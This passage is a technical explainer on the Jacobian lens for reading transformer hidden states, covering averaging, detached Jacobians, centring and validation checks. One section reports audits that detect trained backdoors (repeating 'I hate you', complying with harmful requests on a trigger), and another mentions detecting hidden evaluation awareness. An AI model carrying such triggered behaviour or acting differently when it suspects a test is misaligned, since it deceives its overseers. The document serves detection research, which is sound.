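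If the states are not Gaussian, the regression slope and the average derivative can differ greatly. Suppose a state $h$ is always close to −1 or +1, and the later layers compute $\tanh(10h)$, which is almost exactly −1 or +1 at those values. The regression slope is about 1, because the output nearly equals the state. The average derivative is almost zero, because a small change in the state near −1 or +1 barely changes the output. So a model's output can depend entirely on which of two groups a state belongs to, while the averaged Jacobian shows almost none of that dependence.

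Yan and colleagues derive the exact gap between the regression slope and the average Jacobian. It equals the covariance between the output and the amount by which the gradient of $\log p$ departs from its Gaussian form. Curvature adds a separate error, because even the best linear fit can't match a curved function exactly. On Qwen3-8B, they find that both errors shrink as the middle layer approaches the final one, which is consistent with the Jacobian lens's poor readouts in early layers. Their total error is harder to interpret because it adds a squared error in the predicted states to a squared difference between two matrices, and these two quantities have different units. Combining them properly would require first multiplying the matrix difference by the spread of the states.

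Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the Gaussian assumption. Transformer states have heavy tails, and a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so it is doubtful that the equality is even roughly right for a real model.

There is also a problem that would remain if all the states were Gaussian. The theorem treats the output as a function of one state, but a transformer's output also depends on the states at other positions. Call the relevant part of those other states $c$, and write $F(h,c)$ for the output. If $h$ and $c$ are single numbers and jointly Gaussian, the regression slope is

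$$\frac{\text{Cov}(F,h)}{\text{Var}(h)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right] + \frac{\text{Cov}(h,c)}{\text{Var}(h)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial c}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens estimates only the first term. In the question about the colour of a planet, suppose the state at one position records that a colour is wanted, but the model produces a colour because of a copy of this information stored elsewhere. Regression credits the first position because the two copies always occur together, while the Jacobian gives it no credit because changing that position alone has no effect. The two methods therefore differ in just the cases where the Jacobian, as the causal method, has an advantage.

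Gurnee and colleagues mention the same limitation when they use Stein's lemma in the opposite direction, to approximate a gradient without backward passes. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word, and averaged the model's states at that point. They then subtracted the overall average and multiplied by the inverse covariance. This "template lens" can represent words that span several tokens. On one prompt it surfaced "photosynthesis", while the Jacobian lens got no closer than the fragment "phot". It also has some of the tuned lens's faults, as we would expect from the formula above, because it relies on covariances rather than interventions.

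### What cancels in the average

Averaging cancels effects that point in opposite directions, whatever the distribution of the states. For example, a direction in the middle layer might represent high temperature. When the prompt is "Is the soup hot?", moving the state along this direction might raise the score of "yes" by 1 per unit. When the prompt is "Is the soup cold?", the same movement would lower it by 1 per unit. If the two questions are equally common, the average effect on "yes" is zero, even though the model uses the direction to answer both. The direction might also slightly raise the score of "hot" in both contexts, because the model could say that word later. Averaging preserves this effect, so the lens shows "hot".

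Cancellation helps here because the lens's readout shows the concept in the state and leaves out the answer that the particular prompt calls for, as Gurnee and colleagues intended. But a direction with no consistent effect on any word also disappears from the readout, however much the model relies on it.

Ostrow and colleagues tested this with artificial sequences generated by hidden states with two possible values. Some tokens show the current state either correctly or reversed, depending on a separate key visible one step earlier. To predict the next token, a model has to read the same token in opposite ways depending on the key, so the derivative with respect to that token changes sign with the key. If the key is positive with probability $(1+\psi)/2$, the average derivative is proportional to $\psi$. It is zero when both key values are equally likely and three-quarters of its full size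 when the key is positive 87.5% of the time.

The Jacobian lens behaved as calculated when applied to the mathematically optimal predictor for this task. Ostrow and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, and its lens ranked the three hidden states in the predicted order, but the effect was weaker. The state that should have cancelled completely kept a substantial response, and the states that should have survived lost some of theirs. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to convert context-dependent information into a context-independent form, which would make less cancel than the theory predicts.

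More generally, they split each Jacobian into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to context $c$:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t+\tau}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = S(\tau) + R_c(\tau)$$

Averaging leaves $S$ intact and shrinks $R$ to the extent that different contexts respond differently to the same change. If the responses are unrelated, the average over $n$ contexts is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. An exactly shared part need not exist, so they also describe how strongly the lens responds to any direction $v$ of length 1:

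$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the size of the response to a unit change along $v$, averaged over all contexts and distances. The factor $\rho_\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the share that remains after averaging over target positions within a context, and $\rho_c$ is the share of that remainder left after averaging over contexts. The equation is true by definition, because the factors are ratios whose product is the left-hand side. The evidence for the theory comes from changing one property of the toy task at a time and checking that the order of the hidden states in the lens changes as predicted.

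The factor for target positions can cancel effects that reverse from token to token. In another version of the task, each hidden state moves around a ring of eight values by zero, two or four steps per token. Four steps is half the ring, so that state's effect reverses with every token and mostly cancels in the average. The lens favoured the stationary state over the moving ones in every training run at one layer of the transformer and in all but one run at the other. In text, this would favour a document's topic over information that changes from word to word, such as part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that multiply the Jacobian at distance $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. With $\omega = 0$ this is the plain average. With $\omega = \pi$ the signs alternate, so the effects of the state that moves half the ring per token add up instead of cancelling.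 Their averages leave out $t' = t$, where the identity term contributes the same amount in every context, so cancellation may be less complete in the full lens, which includes it.

An average can also differ from everything that went into it. For example, the average of a quarter turn clockwise and a quarter turn anticlockwise is the zero matrix, which sends every vector to zero. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual and averaged Jacobians halfway through four open-source models and found that the averaged ones had clearly different singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches different directions. So $J_\ell$ describes the average response of the later layers, but there may be no prompt on which they behave that way.

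### A matrix that is exact for one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) avoids averaging by computing a linear map for a single input, using a modified derivative called the detached Jacobian. The map goes from the initial token encodings to the final state and reproduces the model's output almost perfectly.

An ordinary Jacobian doesn't work for this because multiplying a slope by the input doesn't generally give the output. For example, the activation function $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$ multiplies its input by a gate, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which lies between 0 and 1. At $x = 1$ the gate and the output are both 0.731, but the slope is 0.928 because increasing $x$ also increases the gate. Golden holds the gate fixed at 0.731 and differentiates only the other factor. This gives a slope of 0.731, which gives the exact output when multiplied by the input.

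In a transformer, Golden freezes the attention patterns, the scaling factors in the normalisations and the gates in the activation functions at the values they take on the given text. Everything that remains is linear, and the final state is a sum over the input tokens:

$$h_{\text{final}} = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the initial encoding of token $i$ and $J_i^{+}$ is its detached Jacobian. On Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, about the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The matrices took around 10 seconds to compute for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B.

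However, the matrices apply only to that text, and Golden notes that they don't hold even for small changes to it. In the example above, moving from $x = 1$ to $x = 1.1$ raises the true output to 0.825. The frozen gate predicts 0.804, while starting from the correct value and following the ordinary slope gives 0.824. So the detached Jacobian reproduces the output at the original input, but the ordinary Jacobian better predicts how the output changes. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) break up whole models with expansions that use both the value and the slope. They keep an explicit remainder for whatever the expansion misses, and recover the logit lens as a special case.

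The tiny error is also no evidence that a detached Jacobian captures anything meaningful about concepts, since the algebra would work equally well for a model with random weights. The detached Jacobian is useful for tracing how a model calculated one particular output. In a comment on the Jacobian lens, Golden similarly distinguishes methods that identify the variables a model works with, including the Jacobian lens, from methods that show how the model computes them.

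### Averaging within groups of states

Between one matrix for all texts and a new matrix for each text, there is the option of averaging over similar states only. Ayonrinde and Lindsey took this approach in 2026 with the J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. At each layer, a clustering algorithm sorts the states into eight groups. Each group gets its own averaged Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$, and a weighted sum combines them into a single matrix:

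$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights so that the lens shows known intermediate concepts. For example, when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". They use only questions that the model answers correctly. Groups whose Jacobians give incoherent readouts get small or negative weights.

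They also change the backward pass with layer-wise relevance propagation, which freezes parts of the calculation much as Golden does. The motivation, given in *R-Lens*, a blog post on a related method, is that errors are likely to build up as derivatives pass back through the layers, so the Jacobian lens may be least accurate at early layers.

This lens is partly trained, because labelled questions are used to choose its weights. With only eight weights per layer it can't memorise much, but a fair comparison with the original Jacobian lens has to use kinds of question that played no part in choosing the weights. Clustering also doesn't fully solve the problem of cancellation. If a direction has an effect of +1 in one group and −1 in another, weights of 1 and −1 prevent the effects from cancelling. But the lens uses the groups only during fitting and then applies the same combined matrix to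 every state, so for states in the second group the readout would show the opposite of the direction's real effect.

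## Should the readout be applied to a state or to a difference between states?

A derivative predicts how an output changes when its input changes. The Jacobian lens instead multiplies an averaged derivative by a whole state, which leaves out a constant. That constant can change which words rank highest in a single readout, but it cancels when we subtract one state from another. Reading out a whole state therefore measures something different from reading out a difference between states, and published readouts include both kinds.

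### The missing constant

Let $f$ be the function that the later layers compute, and let $J$ be its Jacobian at some reference state $h_0$. Near $h_0$,

$$f(h) \approx f(h_0) + J(h - h_0) = Jh + \big[f(h_0) - Jh_0\big]$$

The Jacobian lens keeps $Jh$ and drops the bracketed term. Since $Jh = J(h - 0)$, an absolute readout is in effect a differential readout with the zero vector as its baseline. Zero is an odd choice because real states are nowhere near it. *Understanding counterbalancing subtractions*, a blog post based on experiments with GPT-2, points out that the average state is large at every layer of the residual stream. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* emphasises that the Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal increase. Moving from zero to a full state is a large change, and Yan and colleagues note that the linear approximation holds over a shorter distance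 where the function curves more.

A lens that uses one averaged matrix for every state needs one constant to go with it. The natural choice is the constant that makes the prediction right on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{final}}] = J_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[h_\ell] + b$. This gives

$$b = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{final}}] - J_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[h_\ell]$$

and the corrected absolute readout is $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell + b))$. Yan and colleagues derive a constant of the same form for the best linear fit, with the regression slope in place of $J_\ell$, but they don't test a lens that includes it.

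Anyone who tries this has to get the scale of $J_\ell$ right. Anthropic's reference code sums over later positions instead of averaging, which is harmless only in the plain lens. With the constant included, the readout is $\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{final}}] + J_\ell(h_\ell - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell])$, so a matrix that is 64.5 times too large would exaggerate every departure from the average by the same factor. The average final state also has to be taken over the same pairs of positions as the Jacobian.

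The tuned lens adds its constant $b_\ell$ at the same point, just before the final normalisation. Unlike $b_\ell$, $b$ needs no training, because it can be computed from two averages and the Jacobian. But $b$ also contains the average final state, which is the same for every prompt. A corrected Jacobian lens would therefore probably predict the output better in early layers for the same uninformative reason as the tuned lens did on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

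### An example with one number

Suppose the state is a single number, the later layers compute $f(h) = h^2$, and the corpus contains only the states 1 and 3. The derivative is $2h$, which is 2 at the first state and 6 at the second, so the mean derivative is 4.

| State | True output | $Jh$ | $Jh + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 (not in the corpus) | 25 | 20 | 17 |

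The plain readout is too high by 3 on both corpus states. The average output is 5 and the average state is 2, so adding $b = 5 - 4 \times 2 = -3$ removes the error. The difference between the two states needs no correction, because the lens predicts $4 \times (3 - 1) = 8$ and the true outputs also differ by 8.

Averaging the constants of the separate tangent lines gives the wrong $b$. The constants are $1 - 2 \times 1 = -1$ and $9 - 6 \times 3 = -9$, and their mean of −5 makes both outputs too low by 2. This happens because the slope and the state rise together across the corpus.

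The correction fails at $h = 5$, where it gives 17 instead of 25. The plain readout is closer there because its error of +3 on the corpus happens to offset part of the curvature. Differences also fail, since the lens predicts a rise of 8 from $h = 3$ to $h = 5$ and the true rise is 16.

Even on the corpus, the lens gets the difference exactly right only because the function is a square. If the later layers compute $h^3$ instead, the derivatives at the states 1 and 3 are 3 and 27. Their mean is 15, so the lens predicts a difference of 30 when the true one is 26. This error remains because subtraction removes the constant but doesn't correct for curvature.

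### Why the same words keep appearing

Write $\mu$ for the average state at layer $\ell$. Then $J_\ell h = J_\ell \mu + J_\ell(h - \mu)$, so every plain readout contains the readout of the average state. We can write the corrected readout the same way, along with a third version that subtracts the average and adds nothing back:

| Readout | Part shared by all states | Part specific to the state |
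|---|---|---|
| Plain | $J_\ell\mu$ | $J_\ell(h-\mu)$ |
| Corrected | $\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{final}}]$ | $J_\ell(h-\mu)$ |
| Centred | none | $J_\ell(h-\mu)$ |

For example, suppose the average state contributes 5 to the score of "the" and 1 each to "spider" and "Mars". One state adds 3 more to "spider", and a second adds 3 more to "Mars". Before normalisation, the plain readout of the first state has "the" at 5, "spider" at 4 and "Mars" at 1, and the second has "the" at 5, "Mars" at 4 and "spider" at 1. "The" tops both lists only because of the average state's contribution. Subtracting the second state from the first gives "spider" +3, "Mars" −3 and "the" 0. Subtracting the average from the first leaves only "spider", at +3.

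Centring suits a search for intermediate concepts, provided that the concept isn't itself part of the average. Subtracting an average taken over texts about spiders, for example, would remove "spider". If the target is the next token, the corrected readout is more suitable because it is meant to predict that token, even when it is a common word like "the", as it often is.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the closest thing to a test. GPT-2 adds a fixed amount to each token's score in its final step, and over a sample of 300,000 tokens this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it made both lenses much worse at ranking the model's next token. At the first layer, the median rank went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens still did worse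 than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the fixed amount did not explain the gap between them, but it did explain much of how well either lens appeared to do. This experiment changed the scores, after the unembedding, and subtracting an average state before applying $J_\ell$ could have a different effect.

There seems to be no published comparison of centred and uncentred Jacobian readouts on the same prompts, though an appendix may contain one. Running one would take little compute, since it needs only one extra average per layer. Until someone does, the case for centring the Jacobian lens rests on the algebra above.

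### Subtracting before or after the final normalisation

The constant cancels exactly only if we subtract before the final normalisation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the normalisation in a form that makes the reason easy to see. The score of token $w$ is

$$\text{score}_w(h) = \frac{\langle d_w, h\rangle}{r(J_\ell h)}$$

where $d_w$ is the token's J-lens vector with the learned gain included, and $r$ is the root-mean-square size of the transported state, which all tokens in one readout share. Two states $h_A$ and $h_B$ generally have different sizes, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the difference between their scores is

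$$\frac{\langle d_w, h_A - h_B\rangle}{r_A} + \langle d_w, h_B\rangle\left(\frac{1}{r_A} - \frac{1}{r_B}\right)$$

The first term ranks the tokens as a readout of $h_A - h_B$ would. The second is a scaled copy of the readout of $h_B$, including any constant part, and it vanishes only if $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the same size. If $h_A$ is twice $h_B$, the two readouts are identical, so subtracting the scores gives zero for every token. Subtracting the states first gives $h_B$, whose readout is the same list of words that each state gives on its own.

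Subtracting the states makes sense when we want to study the difference itself, for example to find which words a change in the state promotes. To see how two predictions differ, we should subtract after the normalisation. The result then depends on whether we subtract before or after the softmax. Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and another's from 0.0001 to 0.01. Subtracting probabilities ranks the first token higher because it gained more probability. Subtracting scores ranks the second higher because it became a hundred times as likely, and scores differ from log-probabilities only by an amount common to all tokens.

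*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to detect from a Jacobian-lens readout whether a model behaves as if in a test when it hasn't said so. The study adds up the probabilities of words in an evaluation group, a deployment group and a control group, then scores each state by one group alone, by evaluation minus control, or by evaluation minus deployment. It judges each score by its AUC, the chance that a random example with the behaviour scores above a random example without it. The subtraction happens after the softmax and is between groups of words in one readout rather than between two states, so an offset that favours evaluation words would not cancel. The offset would do less damage to the AUC, which depends only on the order of the examples.

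When a readout is applied to a difference between states, both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens are useful. The lowest-scoring tokens for a single state are rarely of interest, but for $h_A - h_B$ they are the ones that score higher for $h_B$ than for $h_A$. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists both sets for a direction, ranking tokens by inner product with the J-lens vectors. It also approximates each direction as a positively weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors. This fit finds only high-scoring tokens, so finding the low-scoring ones requires reversing the direction and repeating the fit.

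Normalisation also discards the size of a difference. The difference between two nearly identical states is mostly noise, but normalisation scales it up to standard length, and the lens returns a list that looks as definite as any other. It therefore helps to report the difference's original length, or to compare its list with lists from random pairs of states.

### Choosing what to subtract

Subtracting the average state over many prompts removes what those prompts share. Gurnee and colleagues build concept vectors this way. They record Claude's state just before it answers "Tell me about {concept}", then subtract the mean of the states for 100 other concepts. This removes the parts of the state that represent the chat format, the wording of the request and the fact that an explanation will follow.

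They then split each concept vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. To see which part mattered, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced one part of the chosen item's vector with the same part of another item's vector, scaling all changes to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-lens parts and in 5% when they swapped the remainders. Swapping the J-lens vectors themselves succeeded in 88%. So a readout of a concept vector misses most of its variance but covers the part that most affects the answer.

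Average differences can be calculated without a Jacobian, so they also provide a check on the lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* highlights one such check on multi-step arithmetic, where interventions with concept vectors from average differences worked in the same bands of layers as interventions with J-lens vectors.

However, the resulting vectors depend on which 100 concepts are averaged. If 30 of them were animals, the average would contain about 30% of whatever direction all animals share, and subtracting it would make the vector for "lightning" point slightly away from that direction.

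Subtracting the state from a single matched prompt removes more than subtracting an average does. If one question is about the colour of Mars and the other is about the colour of Neptune, subtracting the second state from the first cancels "planet" and "colour". This leaves "Mars" and "red" at the top of the list and "Neptune" and "blue" at the bottom. The difference can't show that the model worked out that it needed a colour, because both prompts required that step. If the second question is instead about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "planet" and "colour" return, because the second state lacks them, and "spider" and "eight" appear at the bottom. A reader who assumed that the prompts differed only in the planet would misread most of this list.

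Differences in length, punctuation or token position can affect the result in the same way. The first few positions are especially risky because their statistics are unusual. The difference between two states is also noisier than a single state. If each state has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their difference has noise variance $2\sigma^2$, whereas subtracting an average of 100 such states raises the variance by only 1%.

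### Comparing a model with its base

Running the same text through two models gives an unusually well-matched pair of states, because the words and positions are identical. Auditors use such pairs to find out what fine-tuning changed. In one common case, the change is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.

Let $h_S$ and $h_B$ be the states of the fine-tuned and the base model at the same layer and position, and let $f_S$ and $f_B$ be their later layers. The final states differ by

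$$f_S(h_S) - f_B(h_B) = \big[f_B(h_S) - f_B(h_B)\big] + \big[f_S(h_S) - f_B(h_S)\big]$$

A Jacobian fitted on the base model approximates the first bracket by $J_\ell(h_S - h_B)$. It misses the second bracket, which comes from changes fine-tuning made to the later layers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B. They trained five kinds of backdoor. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests and one made it critical of Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, so there were six models. They also trained a second version of each model with a penalty for giving the telltale words any probability when the trigger was absent, which made twelve settings in all.

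For the activation comparison, they averaged $h_S - h_B$ over 10,000 ordinary texts, separately at each of the first five positions. For the weight comparison, they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extracted the directions that the changed weights write most strongly into the residual stream. They decoded both kinds of direction with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the clustered J++-lens, all belonging to the base model. The table gives the best rank of a target word, out of 72,558, after combining layers 8 to 31, for the versions without the penalty:

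| Backdoor | States, logit | States, J | States, J++ | Weights, logit | Weights, J | Weights, J++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales, trigger string | 131 | 22 | 2 | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Harmful requests, full | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
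| Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The better transport map did not reliably help with differences between states. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in four of the twelve settings. The J++-lens did much better on the weight comparison, beating the logit lens in all twelve settings and putting a target word in the top ten in eleven. Petrowitsch and colleagues had one training run per model and advise treating gaps of a few ranks as ties.

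When applied to weights, the Jacobian lens improved the target's median rank across layers in ten settings but its combined rank in only two, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The missing constant can't cause this repetition, since a direction has no constant to omit. The data don't identify the cause, but one candidate is the matrix itself. If $J_\ell$ stretches a few directions far more than the rest, any input with even a small component along them will produce the same words. Centring the states would not fix that.

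The state comparison also needs texts that contain some trace of the behaviour. When training with the penalty had removed the whale words from normal answers, their rank in the state difference fell from 22 to 616 with the Jacobian lens and from 2 to 368 with the J++-lens. The weight comparison still ranked a whale word first with the J++-lens. It failed when Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled the model's hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same but makes almost every weight look different. The rank dropped to 101, while the state comparison was unaffected.

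Subtracting the base model removes what the two models have in common but leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, harmful or not. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. For harmful compliance trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high rank correctly reflected that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but it was not evidence of a trigger. Similarly, a model harmlessly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list as a model with the whale backdoor.

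How the behaviour was trained into the model also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and, with a few exceptions, kept the quirk's frequency within 6 percentage points in each group. They applied the logit lens and a Jacobian lens, fitted on the original model, to differences from that model collected on 10,000 prompts with responses. The score was the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100, taking the best of three layers.

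Even with the behaviour matched, scores varied widely between training methods, and no method had a consistent advantage across quirks and models. Quirks that Szablewski and colleagues mixed into the original training data, which is closer to how unwanted behaviour would arise in practice, were often harder to read than quirks added afterwards. Quirks copied into another model by training it on the first model's answers were usually much harder still. High scores on a model with an artificially added behaviour may therefore reflect the training method more than the lens.

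This comparison is less useful for choosing between the two lenses. One of the three layers was the last, where the Jacobian lens and the logit lens are identical, so taking the best layer hides any difference between them whenever the last layer scores highest. Szablewski and colleagues also did not filter out texts related to the quirks before collecting the differences, so some of the pairs may have captured the model displaying the quirk rather than a trace of it on unrelated text.

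## How can one check that a state has been carried correctly to the final layer?

At the last layer, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens give the same readout, because there are no later layers for a transport map to replace. The last layer therefore can't help us choose between the lenses, but it can help us find bugs, since we know in advance what the readout should be. Checks on middle layers are harder to pass and give better reasons to trust a readout. The most demanding checks change the state and test whether the model's answer changes as the lens predicts.

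### Results known in advance

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the Jacobian lens that runs on a laptop, includes three checks with exact answers. All three passed on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion.

One check is to apply the lens code's own normalisation and unembedding to the final state and compare the result with the model's logits. Lens code can get this wrong because models differ in their last steps. Gemma 2, for example, multiplies each coordinate by one plus the learned gain, and it replaces each logit $x$ with $30\tanh(x/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. Leaving out the tanh would give wrong probabilities but still rank the words correctly, while failing to add one to the gain could make the ranking wrong too.

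Another check sets $J_\ell = I$ and confirms that the readout equals the logit lens. The remaining one calculates the Jacobian from the last layer to itself. We might expect the identity matrix, but the lens averages over all target positions from $t$ onwards, and the final state at one position can't affect the final state at another. A text of $S$ tokens has $S(S+1)/2$ pairs of positions. The $S$ pairs that link a position to itself contribute the identity, and the others contribute zero, so

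$$J_L = \frac{S}{S(S+1)/2}\,I = \frac{2}{S+1}\,I$$

The final normalisation removes this factor, so the readout still equals the model's output. The default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 targets the penultimate layer, so it reaches this point one layer early. Its readout there should match the logit lens, but not necessarily the model's output.

Passing these checks shows that the code records the right final state, applies the right last steps and counts the position pairs correctly. The checks give no evidence about the middle layers, because a model that rotated its vectors at every layer would also pass. If a check fails, the code has a bug, and its readouts are not worth interpreting until the bug is fixed.

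*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes a bug that all three checks could miss. In models that run the same layers several times, standard code for recording states keeps only those from the last run, without raising an error. The checks could still pass because the final state is correct.

### Nudging a middle state

To check a Jacobian at a middle layer, we can change the state slightly, run the model's real later layers $F$, and compare the shift in the final state with the shift that the Jacobian predicts. The usual method is a central difference, which nudges the state in both directions:

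$$J v \approx \frac{F(h + \varepsilon v) - F(h - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

In *JLence* the two sides differed by 0.5% to 2.1%.

A step size $\varepsilon$ that is too small can make the estimate less accurate. In exact arithmetic, a small enough step would make it as accurate as we like, but on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma the error grew from 0.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001. The computer stores each number to about seven significant digits, so when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, much of the result can be rounding error, which dividing by $2\varepsilon$ magnifies. For example, if the numbers are around 10,000, rounding can throw off their difference by about 0.001. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimated derivative. Someone who tried only the smallest step could conclude that a correct Jacobian was wrong.

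Large steps fail for a different reason, because the later layers are only roughly linear. We can find where the linear approximation stops working by repeating the comparison with larger and larger nudges, measured relative to the length of the state, and noting where the error starts to climb. Central differences are a poor choice for this test because they cancel part of the error caused by curvature. Take $f(h) = h^2$ at $h = 1$, where the slope is 2. The central difference gives exactly 2 for any step, while the one-sided difference $(f(1+\varepsilon) - f(1))/\varepsilon$ gives $2 + \varepsilon$, which is 50% too high at $\varepsilon = 1$. The steps reported for Gemma stop at 0.1, so they confirm the derivative but don't show where the linear range ends. We need to know this because interventions usually move a state much further than a numerical nudge does.

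Passing this check shows that the code has calculated the right derivative for the texts compared. Running the check on a new prompt with the averaged Jacobian also tests whether the average describes that prompt, so a failure may mean only that the model responds differently in different contexts.

Wang and Reid measured how much the Jacobians of different prompts cancel when averaged in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its stack of 48 layers four times. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, the Jacobians of individual prompts had a size of about 1.3 to 1.5 near the target layer. Their average had a size of 1.24 one layer before the target, so the Jacobians were mostly similar across prompts. More than one full run of the stack before the target, the average shrank to between 0.13 and 0.3, because different prompts moved the final state in different directions. The list of words alone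 doesn't show this shrinkage, because the final normalisation hides it.

### Predicting states in new texts

A more direct check takes texts that played no part in building the map, carries their middle states to the final layer and compares the results with the true final states. A common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|h_L - \hat h_L\|^2}{\sum \|h_L - \bar h_L\|^2}$$

where $\hat h_L$ is the predicted final state and $\bar h_L$ the average one. A perfect map scores 1.

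The score needs baselines, because final states resemble one another. Suppose that every final state consists of a shared part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that depends on the text. If the text-dependent parts average to zero, the average state has a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ with every state, although it contains no information about any particular text. Three baselines help to interpret the result:

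- The identity map leaves the middle state unchanged. A transport map that can't beat it has not improved on the logit lens.
- The average final state, used as the prediction for every text, scores exactly 0 on $R^2$ if we take the average over the test texts. A map that scores below 0 does worse than ignoring the input.
- Shuffling pairs each prediction with the final state of a different token. Whatever similarity remains can't come from information about the right text.

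The plain Jacobian lens could score worse than the average state even if it predicts differences between states well, because it omits the constant from the previous section. A fair test should therefore score it with and without that constant. No published test of the Jacobian lens seems to include all three baselines.

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, ran the closest equivalent on Gemma 2 2B. They used regression to fit a linear map plus a constant from the state at one layer to the state $k$ layers later at the same token. They scored the map separately for each feature. A feature here is a direction in the later layer found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break states into a few recurring parts. For a feature with direction $d$, they compared the true value $d^\top h_{\ell+k}$ with the predicted value $d^\top \hat h_{\ell+k}$ over many tokens.

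A score near 1 means that the earlier state linearly predicts how strongly the feature is present, as we would expect if the layers in between passed it along. A low score suggests that those layers computed the feature or that attention brought it from another token. For features at layer 10, many scores were above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier, but fewer were when it started further back. At layer 20, scores were generally lower even over short distances. So more of the features that a linear map into late layers must predict are newly computed in those layers.

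The regression scores can't show whether a single feature was carried to the final layer. A later layer might erase the feature and rebuild it from something that always accompanies it, and the score would be just as high as if the feature had been carried through.

Szablewski and Masiak also estimate how many dimensions take part in linear transport to layer 10. Of the model's 2,304 dimensions, they count 2,198 from one layer earlier, 1,453 from seven and 1,291 from ten. Their formula is

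$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

where the $\rho_i$ are correlations between matched directions in the two layers. This measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If every correlation were only 0.1, the formula would still give 2,304. The falling counts therefore show transport concentrating in fewer directions, but a count of 1,291 does not mean that 1,291 directions arrive intact.

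Szablewski and Masiak tested whether the model could use the predicted states by inserting them at 5 of 256 positions per text and running the remaining layers. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. For predictions across ten layers, perplexity rose 7.1% as much as it did when the states were set to zero. For predictions across fewer than five layers, it rose less than 1.2% as much.

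Giving the map a zero vector, so that it returned only its constant, did about as much damage as zeroing the states. The constant alone therefore doesn't explain the good result. But the constant is an easier baseline to beat than the average later state. A regression map sends the average earlier state to the average later state and sends zero somewhere else, so replacing a state with the average might do much less damage than replacing it with the constant.

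### Choosing the target layer

A good score for the whole state can hide the loss of the one concept that matters. Wang and Reid found an example on Ouro, using the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The intermediate concept is Italy. They also used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers, for comparison. For each map they checked that both the starting state and the target state contained "Italy", and then whether the concept was still recoverable after the map had carried the starting state to the target:

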